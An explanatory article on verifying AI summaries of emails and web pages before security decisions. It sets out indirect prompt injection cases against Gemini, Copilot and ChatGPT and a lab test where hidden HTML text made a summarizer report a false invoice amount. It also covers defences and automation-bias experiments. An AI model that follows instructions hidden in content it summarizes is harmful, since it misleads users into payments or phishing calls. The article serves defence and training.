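# Human verification of AI summaries and alerts before security decisions

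## What does it mean to verify an AI summary before a security decision?

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from an email, web page or incident record, and that a person reads instead of the original. People now act on these summaries when they reset a password, call a support number, pay a supplier or close an alert. Each is a security decision, a choice that can expose money, accounts, data or systems. Organisations hear two pieces of advice about such decisions. The first, source reading, is for a person to read the original, or source message, before acting on its summary. The second, out-of-band confirmation, is to check a request or alert through a different channel from the one it arrived on, for instance by phoning a supplier who has sent an email.

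The phone call and the reading check different things, so the call is not just a more thorough version of the reading.

An employee in an accounts department receives a long email from a supplier and asks the assistant in her mail program to summarize it. The summary lists an invoice number, an amount and a due date, then warns that someone has broken into her account and gives a support number to call. This example is hypothetical, but *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a similar demonstration in which a researcher got Google's Gemini assistant to end an email summary with a false alert about a compromised Gmail password and a number to call.

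The alert could be false because the summary misreports an email that contains no warning, or because the summary reports the email accurately enough but the email itself is a fraud. The employee cannot tell which from the summary alone, because the alert looks the same on her screen in both cases.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the match between a summary and its source message. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for it that requires no technical knowledge. The person checking the summary puts "According to" and the name of the source in front of one of its sentences, then asks whether an ordinary reader of the source would agree with the result. "According to the supplier's email, the invoice is due on the 30th" may well pass. "According to the supplier's email, someone has broken into the employee's account"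 fails if the email is only about an invoice.

Some sentences need to be clarified before anyone can test them. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked without context, so Rashkin and colleagues first spell out that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The warning in the supplier case also needs clarifying, but this is harder to do. It is unclear who is giving the warning and whether the account is the employee's mailbox or her login at the supplier's site. In the Gemini demonstration, the alert looked as if it came from Google. Because a summary mixes the sender's claims with the model's additions in a single block of text, Figueroa asks providers to visibly separate generated text from quoted source material.

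A summary can be unfaithful without any attacker. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. In their example, a news article named Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London, and one system's summary called him "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the document never mentioned, as when another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel. In an accounts department, an intrinsic error might attach the amount on one invoice to the due date of another, while an extrinsic error might supply a phone number that was not in the email.

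An addition can also be true. One system correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about the mayoral election, although the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues are willing to accept such additions when they are factually right and improve the summary. That rule is reasonable for news but poor for security decisions, because people who have only the summary cannot tell the true additions from the false ones and have to do the checking that the summary was meant to spare them.

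The "According to" test checks whether each sentence in the summary is supported by the source, but not whether the summary leaves anything out. Suppose the supplier's email asks customers to phone before they pay into any new account, and the model omits that request. Every sentence in the summary would still pass. A person who compares the two texts before a security decision therefore has to look for omissions as well as errors.

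### Authenticity

None of this concerns whether the email should be believed. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude that question, taking the source as given and leaving its quality to other measures. Authenticity covers that question. A source message is authentic if its stated sender sent it and its claim is true.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a narrower concept, *authenticity*, in its security glossary. One definition is "the property that data originated from its purported source", and another adds confidence in the validity of a message or its originator. Confirming the origin alone is not enough here. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send false bank details from the supplier's real address, and the email can pass a technical check on where it came from. The wider definition also requires the claim to be true, so under it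 the email counts as fraudulent.

The same two questions apply to incident records. A summary may be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what a log contains. Even if the summary accurately reports a log entry about a login from abroad, the analyst still has to find out whether the account's owner is travelling or someone else has her password. Rereading the log won't settle that, but calling the owner might.

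### Which check exposes which problem

Each question has two possible answers, which gives four situations.

| | Authentic message | Fraudulent message |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful summary** | There is no problem to expose. Both checks pass and cost only time. | Out-of-band confirmation exposes the fraud. Source reading may find nothing, because the summary matches the message. |
| **Unfaithful summary** | Source reading exposes the error. A call to the sender may miss it. | Source reading exposes the false summary. Out-of-band confirmation exposes the fraudulent message. |

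The top right cell is a familiar fraud. The email asks the employee to pay into a new account, and the summary reports the request accurately, so the email matches the summary when she opens it. She might notice a clue, such as an odd sender address, but a good forgery contains none, and she learns that the request is fake when she phones the supplier.

In the bottom left cell, the supplier is honest and the model has made a mistake. Suppose the email asks for 4,800 pounds and the summary gives the amount as 48,000. The employee phones the supplier to ask whether they sent an invoice this week, and they say yes. She has confirmed that the supplier sent an invoice, but she hasn't caught the wrong amount. She would have seen the right figure if she had read the email first.

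The checks overlap more than the table shows. A phone call can also expose an unfaithful summary. If the employee in the opening case ignores the number in the warning and calls her own company's help desk, the staff can tell her that nobody has touched her account. But this works only when the summary contains a claim that prompts a call and the caller asks the right person the right question. She learns from reading the source that the warning has nothing to do with the supplier and that she should ask the help desk.

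The bottom right cell is awkward because an employee who succeeds at one check may think she has finished checking. She opens the email, sees that it contains no warning, and correctly concludes that the assistant made a mistake. If the invoice is also false and she pays it, she still loses the money.

The opening case could belong in either cell of the bottom row. An attacker may have written the whole email in the supplier's name. But Figueroa also points out that an attacker who gets into a newsletter, customer-management or automated ticketing service can put the manipulation in the emails it sends, so a genuine sender's email can also produce a false alert.

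### Where the advice comes from

The advice to confirm through a number already on file comes from payment-fraud prevention. In its notice *Business E-mail Compromise*, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tells businesses that verify transfers by phone to use "previously known numbers, not the numbers provided in the e-mail request". The advice to read the source comes from research on manipulated summaries, although Figueroa does not go quite that far and asks organisations to train staff that Gemini summaries are "informational, not authoritative security alerts".

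A known contact channel is a phone number, address or site that the organisation held before the request arrived. It matters more that the channel is known than that it is out-of-band. *One Phone Call Can Stop Your Organization from Being a Business Email Compromise Victim*, published by Nacha, which sets the rules for the American ACH payment network, quotes an FBI agent on email payment fraud: "What defeats this? A phone call." Applied literally, that advice would fail in the opening case. The employee received the warning in her mail program and would respond by telephone, which is a different channel, but the attacker would answer. A call protects her only if she or her employer chose the number.

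The choice also has to be made where the attacker cannot see it. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise* (January 2015) advised companies to arrange phone checks early in a business relationship and outside email, so that a hacker could not intercept the arrangement.

### Process controls

Source reading and out-of-band confirmation are both process controls, which are steps that an organisation's procedure requires people to take. The nearest standard term is *operational controls*, which NIST's glossary uses for safeguards that people, rather than systems, primarily implement and execute. A technical barrier works without anyone's attention. Figueroa recommends one such barrier, a filter that scans the assistant's output for phone numbers or urgent security language and suppresses what it finds.

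The two kinds of control can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a payment system holds every transfer to a new account until an employee ticks a box to confirm that she has phoned the supplier. The hold is a technical control and the call is a process control, but the tick does not prove that the call took place. According to the same glossary entry, NIST's main catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, has dropped the category because it is not always clear where a given control belongs. The distinction is still useful because a process control doesn't protect anyone when staff skip it.

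### Indirect prompt injection

The manipulation behind the Gemini alert is called indirect prompt injection. It means placing instructions in content that a model will process, so that the model's output serves whoever wrote that content. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the way language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. A person who asks for a summary of an email wants the email described, but if it contains text worded as a command, the model may carry it out.

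In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the malicious instruction. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and often harms the user. Vassilev and colleagues list wrong summaries, wording chosen by the attacker, and the suppression of information sources among the possible results. Suppression is easy to overlook because an attacker who wants an employee to miss something doesn't need to create a false alert if the summary leaves it out.

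### Automation bias and its two errors

Both checks depend on people who might prefer to trust the summary. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older and more exact definition from Mosier and colleagues, the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, the person relies on the machine's output instead of looking and thinking. This isn't necessarily laziness. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, notes that automated aids are generally accurate, so relying on them usually turns out well.

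Verifying an AI summary can go wrong in two ways. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice even though other available information contradicts it. The terms come from work on aircraft cockpits, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies them to clinicians who take advice from AI.

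An analyst who closes an alert because its summary left out a failed login makes an omission error, as does an employee who pays into a new account because her summary left out the line asking her to phone first. Confirmation can't easily prevent these errors, because nothing in the summary gives anyone a reason to call. Reading the source at least gives the employee a chance to see the missing line.

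If she calls the number in the false warning, she makes a commission error. Under Skitka's definition, people make this error when they follow a directive without verifying it against other information, or when they follow it despite contradictory signs. One employee calls without ever opening the supplier's email. Another opens it, finds no warning there, decides that the assistant must have detected something she cannot see, and calls anyway. A rule that staff must read the source message helps only the first employee.

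## How can a summary contain an alert that the message does not?

A mail program receives an email as code and displays it as a page. The code contains the words of the message and settings for their size, colour and position, and some settings make words invisible on the screen. The recipient sees only the displayed page, but if an assistant works from the code, its model also receives the hidden words.

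A language model cannot reliably identify instructions in a message as coming from a stranger with no authority to give them. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a basic summarizer that the security company Forcepoint built for a test. An add-in in the mail program reads the message, and a script joins its headers and body into one block of text. The script sends the block to a language model with a short instruction to summarize it, and the add-in displays whatever the model returns. No step warns the model that the block may contain instructions it should ignore.

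Language models are trained to follow instructions in ordinary language, which lets a user ask for a summary but also makes indirect prompt injection possible. Microsoft (2025) describes the risk as inherent in current language models and notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection. Hiding the injected text keeps the recipient from noticing it, but a model may also follow visible text.

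The mail program then shows the answer in its own panel, with the same font and layout as every other summary. The user sees an outsider's sentence where they expect output from Google or Microsoft.

### Demonstrations on commercial assistants

The Gemini demonstration, published in July 2025 by 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of security flaws in AI products, worked this way. Figueroa explains that the email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter would find only harmless prose, and that nothing happened until the recipient asked for a summary. He rates the risk as moderate because an attacker could send such an email in bulk but would still need recipients to use the summary feature. Similar attacks on Gemini were reported in 2024 and Google had published countermeasures, but the technique still worked in 2025. Figueroa reports one successful demonstration and no success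 rate. He warns that the same weakness affects Gemini in Google's document, slide and file-search tools, because it reads material from outsiders there too.

In early 2026 the security company Permiso found that the outcome of a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot depended on where the user asked for the summary. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares the "Summarize" button at the top of a message in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings.

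The Outlook button refused to summarize an email with an obvious injection. Given a longer, more realistic email, it sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes one with fragments of the injected text. The chat pane was more resistant and usually ignored the injection or refused to answer, although it complied in some mail clients. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to give an ordinary summary with the attacker's text at the end. Permiso doesn't report how many times it tested each one, so these results can rank the three but can't provide failure rates.

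Because of these differences, an organisation that tests its assistant with one crude injection and sees it fail in Outlook learns little about Teams, or about how Outlook would handle a better-written injection. Employees are unlikely to know that the three interfaces behave differently, since all of them carry the Copilot name. Permiso also argues that users trust a summary panel more than the email underneath it, though the company tested only the software and did not study users.

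In another test, Copilot looked up the user's recent Teams messages while summarizing an email and put some of what it found inside a link the attacker had supplied. Clicking the link could have sent that content to the attacker. Permiso says theft isn't guaranteed, because the result depends on the user's permissions and the organisation's other controls. The test shows that a summary can draw on real internal information from outside the email. Permiso adds that an attacker could use such information to make false output more convincing. An employee who sees a correct internal detail in a warning may take it as proof that the warning is genuine.

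Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within five days. Fixes had reached all the affected products by 11 March. The next day Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft had traced part of the problem to how certain mail clients displayed content and handled links. Fixing this can make a dangerous link harmless, but doesn't by itself ensure that the surrounding text is true. Permiso does not report repeating its tests after the fix.

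Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, applied the same idea to web pages instead of email. The researchers opened a page in the Firefox browser and asked ChatGPT to summarize it. ChatGPT gave a real summary, followed immediately by a false notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to click. This worked on a project page at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on an ordinary web page that Permiso had set up. The company says Firefox wasn't at fault, because the browser only passed the page to ChatGPT.

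Mail filters offer no protection here, since the victim only has to visit a page and ask for a summary. ChatGPT also displayed images from addresses that the page supplied. Loading these images revealed to the attacker the reader's internet address and when ChatGPT produced the answer. The image could also be a QR code, which a victim would scan with a phone, bypassing the link checks on the office computer. Scanning the code might feel like a separate check, although the attacker chose the destination.

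OpenAI did not accept the finding as a new vulnerability. It marked Permiso's first report, of 29 April, as not reproducible because the report lacked detail. On 1 May Permiso sent a fuller version, which OpenAI first classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew of the issue. Permiso's timeline ends with publication and records no fix, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed one by early October 2026. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack changes what ChatGPT displays without breaking into ChatGPT itself.

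### The Forcepoint test

Figueroa and Permiso showed that these attacks can work. Gibney's August 2026 test is more useful as a measurement because he set the success criteria before running it and reported every outcome.

Gibney used two emails about an invoice that looked almost identical in Outlook, but one also contained hidden text with a different amount and different dates. The recipient of that email saw 537 characters, while the summarizer sent 1,009 to the model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The extra 472 characters were the hidden text. He ran each email through the summarizer ten times.

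| Content of the summary | Clean email | Manipulated email |
|---|---|---|
| False amount (46,200 euros) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time (3 September, 14:00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| True deadline (21 August) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. In all ten manipulated summaries, the false details replaced the true ones, and none mentioned that the email contained anything else, so a reader had no contradiction to notice. In the email itself, the only visible trace was some extra white space above the sign-off.

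These summaries contained no alert. An accounts employee who has learned to distrust security warnings in summaries would have no reason to distrust this summary, which gives her an amount and a date, as she would expect.

Gibney states that he tested only one message on one model and deliberately left out every recommended safeguard, which he calls the most vulnerable way to build such a system. He also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. That makes the test easier to reproduce, but it also means that the ten runs were close to ten repetitions of a single observation. The injection succeeded in all ten runs with this email, but that doesn't show that ten different emails of this kind would all succeed.

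The test also does not show how often a commercial product would fail. Gibney says that he did not attack Outlook or any named summarizer, and a product with filters might have stopped this email, just as Copilot refused some of Permiso's. He describes an isolated laboratory with invented data. That does not support the claim, attributed to him in an article by the security company ReversingLabs, that the measurement proves the attack works reliably "in production conditions". He expects other models to give similar results without safeguards, which is plausible, but he did not test any.

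The result is most relevant to organisations that write their own summarizer by connecting a mailbox to a language model, because a small in-house tool could easily resemble the one Gibney built.

### Errors without an attacker

A model can also create a false alert by mistakenly leaving out context. Suppose a supplier sends its customers a newsletter about fraud, explaining that criminals are telling people their accounts have been compromised. If the summary leaves out that this is what criminals are saying, an employee could read that her own account has been compromised.

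Lost qualifications are harder to notice than invented facts, because every important word in the summary may come from the source. An incident record might describe a "possible" password theft that "nobody has confirmed", and the summary might report a password theft. In a long email thread, someone might report a break-in in the first message and explain in the fifth that it was a false alarm. If the summary includes only the first message, somebody will reset passwords needlessly. The reverse is worse, because an analyst may close a real case if the summary includes an early message calling the incident a false alarm but omits a later correction.

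Good figures for how often this happens in office email are hard to find. Figueroa and Permiso looked for attacks and did not measure ordinary errors. Gibney's 2026 test provides a small measurement, since half of it used an unmanipulated email. All ten summaries of that email gave the right deadline and name, and none contained the false amount or date.

Ten correct summaries are very weak evidence of the general error rate, however. A summarizer that made a serious mistake in one email out of four would still summarize ten different emails without a serious mistake about 6 per cent of the time (0.75 multiplied by itself ten times). Gibney used only one short email, at a temperature of zero, and recorded four items in each summary, so an error elsewhere would not have appeared in his results. To estimate the rate for supplier emails or incident records, someone would have to compare summaries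 with originals across a large sample, including long threads and messages with conditions attached.

If a model invents a phone number by mistake, the number probably won't reach a criminal, whereas an attacker chooses the number and can aim the false statement at a particular decision. But a filter that looks for attacks won't catch the model's mistakes, because there is no attack to detect.

### Technical defences and their limits

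Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. It prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, but calls deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection an open research problem. An organisation that relies on a detector should therefore expect it to miss some attacks.

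The first remedy Gibney lists is to pass only visible text to the model. This would have stopped his own attack, because the model would never have received the 472 hidden characters. But it doesn't help against visible instructions. People ask for summaries of long pages and threads because they don't want to read them, so they may never see an instruction near the end.

The program that prepares the text also has to work out what a person would see, whatever formatting the sender has used. Apollo Raines, who develops an AI code-review service, describes this as an arms race in which each new encoding trick creates another vulnerability. TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI* says he still thinks every provider should strip hidden content.

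**Detecting hidden text.** A mail filter can treat hidden text as suspicious regardless of its content. In the ReversingLabs article, Steve Wilson argues that deciding whether a sentence is secretly a malicious instruction is hard, but noticing that an email contains a large amount of text its recipient cannot see is much easier. Wilson founded and co-chairs the GenAI Security Project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Nearly half of Gibney's manipulated email was invisible, so a filter that compared the visible text with the full text would have found a large difference.

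Hidden text also has innocent uses, such as the preview line in many newsletters, so a filter that quarantines every message that contains it will stop some legitimate mail. Ordinary mail systems may not remove hidden text. Gibney's hidden text survived delivery and display in Outlook, and he warns against assuming that routine filtering will deal with it.

**Marking outside text as untrusted.** Microsoft's Spotlighting technique helps a model tell the user's request from the outside text it is supposed to process. The software can put random markers around that text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert all of it into a code that the model can read. A standing instruction tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft classes the technique as probabilistic because it depends on the model following that instruction.

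Microsoft also uses Prompt Shields, a separate classifier that scans incoming text for signs of known attacks before the model answers. Attackers can adapt to a classifier. To study how they do it, Microsoft ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to get past defences of this kind, and then released over 370,000 of their prompts for research.

**Filtering the summary.** The software can check the output instead. Figueroa's filter for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language would probably have caught the false Gemini alert. Microsoft blocks certain images and untrusted links outright, so that they cannot carry a user's data to an attacker. This deterministic defence works even when the injection has succeeded.

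A filter for phone numbers and links is much less useful against false statements. It generally won't stop a wrong invoice amount, and it can't restore a sentence that the model left out. It will also remove genuine phone numbers, but this matters little for security decisions because the employee should be using a number from her organisation's own records.

A program could also compare the amounts, dates and names in a summary with those in the visible email. This check would have flagged the 46,200 euros in Gibney's test. It would work less well when a summary drops a qualification, because the summary then adds no new figure or name.

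**Microsoft's current protections.** According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to customers, Defender for Office 365 now scans incoming email for prompt injection. It classes these attempts as phishing and automatically quarantines high-confidence cases before an assistant can process them. Microsoft began a public preview in July 2026, and an update on 2 September postponed general availability from early September to early October. The protection is on by default, but only for customers with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5.

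The notice gives no detection rate. It mentions attacks that steal information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its standing instructions, but not false invoice amounts. The filter may still catch a false amount if the wording around it resembles a known attack.

The filter covers only incoming email. Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* emphasizes that it does not make files, Teams messages or web pages safe. For files, Microsoft has a separate feature that shows investigators which ones Defender has flagged for injection during Copilot interactions. That can help them trace an attack, but the user may already have acted on Copilot's answer.

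Shared mailboxes are another possible gap. Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user can access, including one that receives invoices from outside the organisation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) therefore advises organisations to license the protection for shared mailboxes that receive external email.

The same article describes a stricter option, a rule that stops Copilot from using external email when it answers. The rule also applies to messages that arrived before the organisation turned it on, and it works without a Plan 2 licence. It removes much of the risk from outside senders, but in an accounts department it would also stop Copilot from using emails from suppliers.

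According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may respond to suspicious content by warning the user, leaving the suspicious part out of its answer, or declining to use any of the material. If a user asks for a summary of several emails and one of them is malicious, Gemini may not produce a summary at all. The document gives no figures on how often Gemini does any of this. A refusal is the clearest outcome for a security decision because the user has to go back to the email. A partial summary needs more care, since the excluded text might have been harmless and important.

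Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past all of this, so it asks for the user's explicit consent to actions it can't otherwise make safe. For example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This works well when the user only needs to judge the draft on the screen. It is weaker when she approves a payment because of a summary, since an attacker may have changed the information she would use to judge the payment.

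### Evidence of use by criminals

Researchers staged all of the attacks described so far. When the Copilot findings appeared in March 2026, the researchers stressed that they had not found widespread exploitation (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). Office 365 for IT Pros asserts that attackers began using prompt injection against Copilot soon after its introduction, but gives no cases or counts.

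Signs of criminal interest grew during the summer. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents, assistants that can take actions as well as write text. Wilson was more cautious in September. He told ReversingLabs that he saw signs that attackers were experimenting and that people were discussing and selling such tools in underground communities, but he had not seen evidence that this was "a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet".

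Newer evidence shows that criminals have at least tried this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 7 October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. According to TecnoAndroid, the visible part of these emails looks like routine business and may come with an attachment and a password to open it. The hidden part addresses the assistant and is meant to make its summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

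Unlike the Gemini demonstration, in which a harmless-looking email led to a false alert, the Barracuda case involves a fraudulent email that the summary makes look legitimate. An employee who had learned only to ignore alerts in summaries would not be protected.

The finding doesn't contradict Wilson's judgement that the technique is real but not yet routine, which still looks like the best reading of the public evidence. Neither report gives the size of the campaign or the number of assistants that produced the summary the attackers wanted. Some cases could be missing from the record, however, because a victim who calls a number from a false summary may never learn that the email contained hidden text, and her employer may record the loss as an ordinary phone scam. Microsoft's new filter labels the injections it detects, which could eventually give a better idea of how many such emails are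 in circulation, but not of how many people they have deceived.

### What the researchers advise

Figueroa recommends that users treat summaries as information, not as authoritative alerts. Underhill's report on Copilot similarly suggests teaching employees to regard them as "derived interpretations". On either view, employees should not act on a security warning in a summary panel as if it came from Google or Microsoft, however official it looks.

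Gibney adds that the model's output is as untrusted as the email it summarizes, and he recommends checking it against the source. This is the more useful rule for an accounts department because it covers false amounts and omissions as well as alerts. In his test, anyone who opened the email could still see the true amount, but he did not study whether people would open it or notice the difference.

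Raines says the protection has to be in the tools, and partly in the model itself, because people have learned to distrust emails but not their assistants. He still lists human approval of payments as a necessary measure, alongside filters and sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment where it can do less damage).

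## How often do people check automated output before acting on it?

Nobody appears to have measured how often employees open a source message before making a security decision based on its AI summary. The closest evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, where researchers studied automated advice long before email programs had assistants. In a simulation, the researcher decides when the advice will be wrong and knows what other information the person could have checked, so mistakes are easy to count. Newer studies cover people using language models, but mostly for shopping, academic searches and general office questions.

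### Skitka's flight simulation

Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task on a computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press a particular button. These 100 events were spread over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each.

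Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to report six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The correct information was on the same screen as the aid's messages.

On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unreported events, or about 41 per cent. The students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3 per cent, so the events were evidently easy to notice for people who knew they would get no alerts. Skitka counted any button press, even of the wrong button, as noticing the event, so a miss meant the student did not react at all.

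The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, because the other students received no directives. A button press also doesn't show whether the student looked at the gauge first.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the gap was wider, at 83.03 against 71.85. The overall score is a reasonable measure of whether an assistant saves work, but it is a poor guide to security decisions, because an attacker can choose a message that the assistant gets wrong, and a single false payment may cost more than many good summaries save.

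The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain the errors. They estimated that it reported about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. An employee who says that AI summaries are often wrong may still act on them.

Responsibility seems to matter more. Students who felt that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Skitka's report contradicts itself on trust. According to the text, students who found the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors, but in the correlations printed beside it, students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors. The analysis included only 39 students,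 so neither version is strong evidence.

### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

A student who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and decided to believe the aid. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios, given to groups of 70, 69 and 61 students. Each scenario described what both the computer and the gauges indicated, so nobody could overlook the gauges.

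In the aircraft scenario, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and -1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, compared with -0.01 and 0.04 in similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant.

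The students had no general preference for the computer when they had both sets of information in front of them. In the aircraft scenario, they mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and dismissed them. This is encouraging for source reading because it suggests that an employee who reads both the summary and the email will weigh them sensibly.

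The averages don't show that, in the aircraft scenario, some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. In the car and power-plant scenarios, where one source called for action and the other indicated that all was well, students also tended to favour the source that called for action, sometimes even when it was less reliable.

A false security alert has the same structure, because the summary calls for action and the email does not. In the car scenario, people no longer preferred to act when that meant stopping in a dangerous part of town. Phoning a support line seems harmless, so an employee who sees that the email contains no warning may still call to be safe. However, choices in an imagined scenario are weak evidence of what people do at work, and Skitka wanted to see the result repeated in more realistic settings.

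### Looking without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, directly recorded whether participants looked at the readings, whereas Skitka had to infer from button presses whether students had looked at the gauges. Participants ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify its cause and order a repair. To see the readings they needed, they had to click on a tank, a valve or a graph. The computer logged each click and showed the reading for ten seconds.

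In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a whole session and passed a test on the system. Fourteen of them then worked without help. The other 42 used one of three versions of an aid that diagnosed each fault. The versions differed in how much of the repair they took over. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

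While the aid was working properly, the students opened 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnoses. This figure is the closest this literature comes to a direct measure of how often people check.

The checking rate fell when checks took more work. It was 97.6 per cent for faults that students could confirm with two readings, and 91.1 per cent for those that also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. On these hardest faults, students whose aid would carry out the whole repair skipped more of the check than the others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for flaws in software, cites a systematic review of clinical decision aids that also linked automation bias to the effort of verifying the advice.

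After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Thirteen of the 14 students working without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed, while the other 11 had.

The timing of the clicks suggested that students who missed the error had kept checking out of routine after they stopped paying attention to what the readings showed. They spent their usual amount of time on each reading, while students who caught the error spent longer than they had before, as if something had made them stop and think.

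Manzey and colleagues tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
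|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all | 11 | 5 |

Four of the five students in the last cell could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the reading they had opened showed that it was much lower. Only one of the 11 students could describe the contradiction and had followed the aid anyway, and he gave no clear reason.

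The numbers are small, and faulty recall doesn't prove inattention. Even among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, four (about one in 20) couldn't recall all of the readings, compared with four out of five of those who had opened everything and still accepted it. That difference suggests inattention, as do the logs from the first experiment.

The results also fit Skitka's scenarios better than they first seem to. Before making any choices, the students in those scenarios had to answer questions showing that they understood what the computer and the gauges recommended. They were therefore aware of the contradiction, unlike most of the students who went wrong in the capsule. In both sets of experiments, people who were aware of a contradiction seldom ignored it merely because a computer had given the other answer.

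The share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid varies too much for a single figure to be useful. It was 43 per cent in the first experiment and 12.5 per cent in the second, where half the students had already seen the aid fail once, which made them more careful. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies with a similar task, in which the figures were 21 and 75 per cent.

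### Why opening the document is not enough

People can look at a document without taking it in, which is a serious problem for any rule that only requires them to open it. For example, a summary might report a 4,800-pound invoice as 48,000 pounds at a company that requires staff to open every invoice email before paying. An employee who expects to see 48,000 could open the email, glance at the figure without noticing the difference, and approve the payment while still following the rule.

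The company's records won't reveal the mistake, because a log can show that she opened the email but not whether she read it carefully. Asking her may not help either, because she may sincerely remember seeing the larger amount, just as three of the students remembered a normal flow of nitrogen. The company would need some evidence of what she read to find out whether she took in the figure.

Time spent on the email would be a slightly better sign of checking than whether it was opened, since the students who caught the error slowed down. But they slowed down because they had noticed something, so making an employee keep an email open for 30 seconds would not necessarily help them catch errors.

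The remedy also depends on whether people fail to open the email, open it without paying attention, or read it but don't believe it. If they don't open it, the organisation can make it easier to reach or require them to open it. If they open it without paying attention, the organisation has to give them a reason to look at particular details. Explaining why the email is more trustworthy than the summary mainly addresses disbelief, which accounted for one of the 11 errors in the second experiment.

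### Does it matter which text people see first?

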